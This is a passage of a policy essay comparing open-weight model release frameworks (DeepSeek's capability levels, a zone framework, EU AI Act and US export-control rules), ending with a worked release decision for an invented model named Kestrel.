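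Before publishing weights, DeepSeek therefore tests the model with the service's safeguards switched off. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that the company evaluates what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that release channel reduce the risk enough. Testing inclination is less useful for published weights than for a hosted model, because someone who wants to misuse the weights can change the model's inclinations by fine-tuning it. Switching off the safeguards is also a milder test than OpenAI's for gpt-oss, in which researchers trained the model to be dangerous.

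DeepSeek then gives the model a level in each area of risk, whatever its overall ranking:

| Level | Ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards, a test without the service's protections, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
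| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, recorded internally, and the committee's approval |

A red line is an outcome DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek took its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

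DeepSeek also records how much each release adds to the risk, by itself and together with earlier releases. This could reveal a series of small increases that add up to a large one, and few developers do it. But 程 doesn't mention a total risk at which DeepSeek would stop releasing.

It isn't clear whether the policy is in force. On 4 December 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and had to rely on copies other people had saved. DeepSeek may be correcting the text or reconsidering the policy. The design is worth studying either way, because other developers could adopt it.

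### Zones, and a stricter burden of proof

The framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even if people remove the safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by hosting the model while it evaluates the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

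The zones depend on the harm a model could do, while DeepSeek's levels start from how the model compares with others. Tse and colleagues ask where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do at worst, and how well society could cope. So a model could move from yellow to green because hospitals and banks have fixed their software, even if no rival has published anything.

This is closer to what people care about but harder to apply. The framework relies on an overall judgement of the four considerations, not a formula, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. It cites Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access but doesn't assign that model a zone.

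In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose release tiers with a stricter burden of proof. They would release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that the developer can mitigate the risks effectively. They reject precedent as a reason to publish, so being weaker than an existing open-weight model wouldn't be enough. They also note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

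Taken literally, their standard might block almost every strong model, because even tests that can reveal danger can't prove that a model is safe. The standard would work better if it required the developer's model to pass specific tests. Özcan and colleagues also point out that some of the ten most-downloaded text models on Hugging Face are about 400 times larger than others. A sensible rule would exempt the smallest models from most of this procedure.

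### Weaknesses of comparing models

DeepSeek's levels depend on what rivals have published. Suppose a model can build working exploits for 34 per cent of a set of software flaws, and the best open-weight model can do so for 22 per cent. The first model is at L2. If a rival then publishes an open-weight model that manages 36 per cent, the first model drops to L1, though its weights haven't changed. The drop reflects a real change, because withholding the first model now protects fewer people. But the comparison sets no limit on how capable a model can be and still drop to L1.

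The best open-weight model, which sets the standard, gets stronger only when a developer publishes at L2 or L3, so a fixed limit matters most at those levels. DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis at both, but in 程's account it explicitly requires a safety margin only at L3.

The level can also depend on which test the developer chooses. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much lower at building attacks. GLM-5.3 would be at L3 on the first test and L2 on the second when compared with Mythos 5. Someone would also have to decide whether Mythos 5 counts as a reference model, since only vetted organisations can use it. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews, so its staff could defend either answer.

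Comparing abilities also doesn't account for who can run the model. A new model might be slightly weaker than the best open-weight one but run on a gaming computer, while the best one needs $200,000 worth of chips. The new model would be at L1, even though publishing it would give many more people access to similar abilities. DeepSeek could avoid this by also comparing each model with the best one that runs on similar hardware.

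DeepSeek itself decides whether its models meet its release rule. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams including safety, legal and product, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also separates the people who evaluate a model from those who manage its release, which should help. But the committee's regular members all work for a company that wants to release its models. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will reliably follow their own safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests.

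Outsiders would have particular trouble checking the safety margin at L3. DeepSeek promises that each model card will summarise its test results and its reasons for publishing the model, but it doesn't promise to release the full analysis. A reader might learn that DeepSeek considered the margin sufficient, but not how big it was. DeepSeek could publish the limit, the model's score and the uncertainty without helping an attacker, and show the rest to an outside auditor.

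### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act gives open-source models a limited exemption. A provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The licence has to be open. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict commercial use or require some users to get a separate commercial licence. DeepSeek's MIT licence meets this condition, but Kimi K3's probably doesn't, because large hosting companies need an agreement with Moonshot AI.

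The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. Tse and colleagues note that the provider of such a model must evaluate it, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, whatever the licence. Epoch AI estimates that neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2.5 reached the threshold. A computing threshold is easy to check, but it can miss a model that modest further training has made very good at cyberattacks.

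People who modify a model can become its provider under the Act, but the Commission's guidelines suggest this usually happens only if they use more than a third of the original training computation. Someone who removes a model's refusals for a few dollars uses far less than that, though other laws may still punish what they do with the modified model.

The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could end access to a hosted model within hours, but it wouldn't remove copies of the weights that people had already downloaded. The Act therefore affects an open-weight release mainly by imposing duties before publication.

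### What export controls can reach

American export controls generally don't cover software or technical information that is already freely available to the public. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones, so its threshold would have moved much like DeepSeek's levels. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

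A government can still restrict what nobody has published, such as a stronger version of the model. It can also limit sales of the chips needed to run or retrain the published model, and forbid its citizens to help a foreign weapons programme use it. These measures can slow a state or large company that needs thousands of chips, but they do very little against someone who has the file and rents a few chips in another country.

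A developer that thinks its model might need an export licence should therefore settle this before publishing.

### A worked decision for a hypothetical model

Kestrel, a language model with 60 billion parameters, and its test scores are invented. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations. At $2 per chip-hour, repeating the training run would cost about $7.5 million. The company that built it would like to publish the weights because universities and hospitals want to run Kestrel on their own machines.

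Before training began, the company adopted this rule:

1. In each area of risk, compare the model with the best open-weight and closed models on tests named in advance. Include the best open-weight model of similar size. If the results disagree, use the higher level.
2. Before testing, remove the model's refusals and train it for the dangerous task, as a professional team of attackers might. Do the same to the open-weight models.
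3. Don't publish weights unless there is 95 per cent confidence that the altered model succeeds in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts at a complete simulated break-in. Run these attempts against up-to-date software.
4. Allow one exception to this limit, for a model that is no better in any area of risk than one of similar size that anyone can already download.
5. Have an outside laboratory repeat the decisive tests, and publish the results with the decision.
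6. Test again after any important change to the model, its tools or the way people will get it.

The 5 per cent limit is a judgement about how much danger is tolerable, and another company might reasonably choose a lower one. A real rule would also need fixed limits for the other areas of risk. The example leaves those limits out and assumes that Kestrel is at L1 for manipulation and loss of control.

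The comparisons give these results:

| Area | Kestrel | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: questions on laboratory problems | 41% | 52% | 60% | L1 |
| Cybersecurity: exploits built in 400 tasks | 34% | 22% | 48% | L2 |

In biology, the best open-weight model of Kestrel's size scores 44 per cent, so Kestrel stays at L1. In cybersecurity, Kestrel's 12-point lead is too large to attribute to chance, which would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points on 400 tasks. The weights are a single file, so the company can't publish the harmless part of Kestrel and withhold the rest, and the cybersecurity result decides the release.

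Kestrel succeeds in 2 of 60 simulated break-ins, or 3.3 per cent. It doesn't pass, because the company can't be confident that Kestrel's true success rate is below 5 per cent. Even a model with a true rate of 10 per cent would succeed at most twice in 60 attempts about 5 per cent of the time. Kestrel would have passed if it had failed all 60 attempts, because a model with a true rate of 5 per cent would fail them all only 4.6 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

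The company also estimates how much time it would gain by withholding the weights. A closed model matched Kestrel's cybersecurity score three months ago. If open-weight models are about six months behind closed ones in this area, someone will probably release an open-weight equivalent in about three months. Until then, a criminal without millions of dollars would have to steal Kestrel or get past a hosted service's protections.

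The company has five options:

| Option | Cost of replacing what it withholds | What outsiders can check | What they can reproduce | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | About $7.5 million, plus data and staff, until an equivalent appears | The method and scoring, but not Kestrel's behaviour | A similar model, if they can pay for training | It can publish weights later, but can't take back the code |
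| Weights filtered for biology | Little computing, though suitable biology texts may be expensive; the cyber ability isn't withheld | The filtered model's behaviour and internals | Tests of the filtered model | No |
| Staged weights | As for hosted access at first; nothing after the last stage | What early users may examine, then the weights | Early users' tests, then everyone's | Only until the weights go out |
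| Full release | Nothing is withheld, but users need hardware | The data, the method and the model | The tests, and a near-identical model for about $7.5 million | No |
| Hosted access | As for code only, or less if distillation works well | The service's behaviour, and more with permission | Tests, while that version stays available | Yes, though not the answers people have already collected |

Full release breaks the rule. Filtering would address biology, where Kestrel is already behind, and would require a second training run costing $7.5 million. Nobody has shown that filtering can remove a model's ability to build exploits and still leave it good at programming. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent plan to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models. Kestrel's developer could try this too, but it would have to check whether those abilities came back after further training.

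The company chooses hosted access. It first lets selected software maintainers and security teams use Kestrel, then opens a filtered service to everyone. It also publishes the inference and evaluation code so outsiders can check how it calculated the scores. It keeps the training code private for now because releasing it would save a rival or a state some work. University researchers can apply for deeper access on the company's servers, but hospitals that can't send their data off-site will have to use another model.

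This choice gives the company more paperwork in the EU. Kestrel is below the threshold for presumed systemic risk, so publishing the weights under the MIT licence could have exempted the company from the documentation duties. A hosted model doesn't qualify for the exemption. The law therefore creates a slight incentive to make the riskier choice, although writing documentation costs little compared with training the model.

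The company doesn't promise a date for releasing the weights. It will repeat the break-in test every month against current software. As maintainers fix the flaws that Kestrel can exploit, its break-ins may start to fail, and the same weights could then meet the release rule. That would be a change in society's ability to cope, which is a factor in the zone framework but not in a comparison with other models.

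### Which facts would change the choice

| If this were different | The company would |
|---|---|
| Kestrel fails all 60 break-in attempts | Publish the weights after a period for vetted defenders, because Kestrel passes the limit but is still at L2 |
| A rival publishes a similar-sized model that does at least as well on every test | Publish the weights under the exception |
| Kestrel leads in biology and is behind in cybersecurity | Consider paying for a filtered version and publishing it if it passes the tests, while hosting the unfiltered one for approved laboratories |
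| Someone steals the weights and posts them online | Warn defenders at once and give researchers a verified copy, since secrecy no longer protects anyone |
| Customers resell access to people the company has banned | Limit the strongest cyber functions to verified organisations |

A better score in mathematics or translation wouldn't change the decision, and neither would a large customer's request for a copy of the weights.

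The rival's release is the most likely of these changes. The exception for it is open to criticism because a second model gives attackers an alternative if hosting platforms remove the first, and they might combine the strengths of both. But once the rival's model is out, withholding Kestrel would do little to stop misuse and would still keep universities and hospitals from running it themselves. The exception also never allows the company to publish a model stronger than what people can already download. To use the exception, the company would need an outside laboratory to confirm that the rival's model does as well as Kestrel on the same tests. It should arrange this now, since it expects such a model in about three months.
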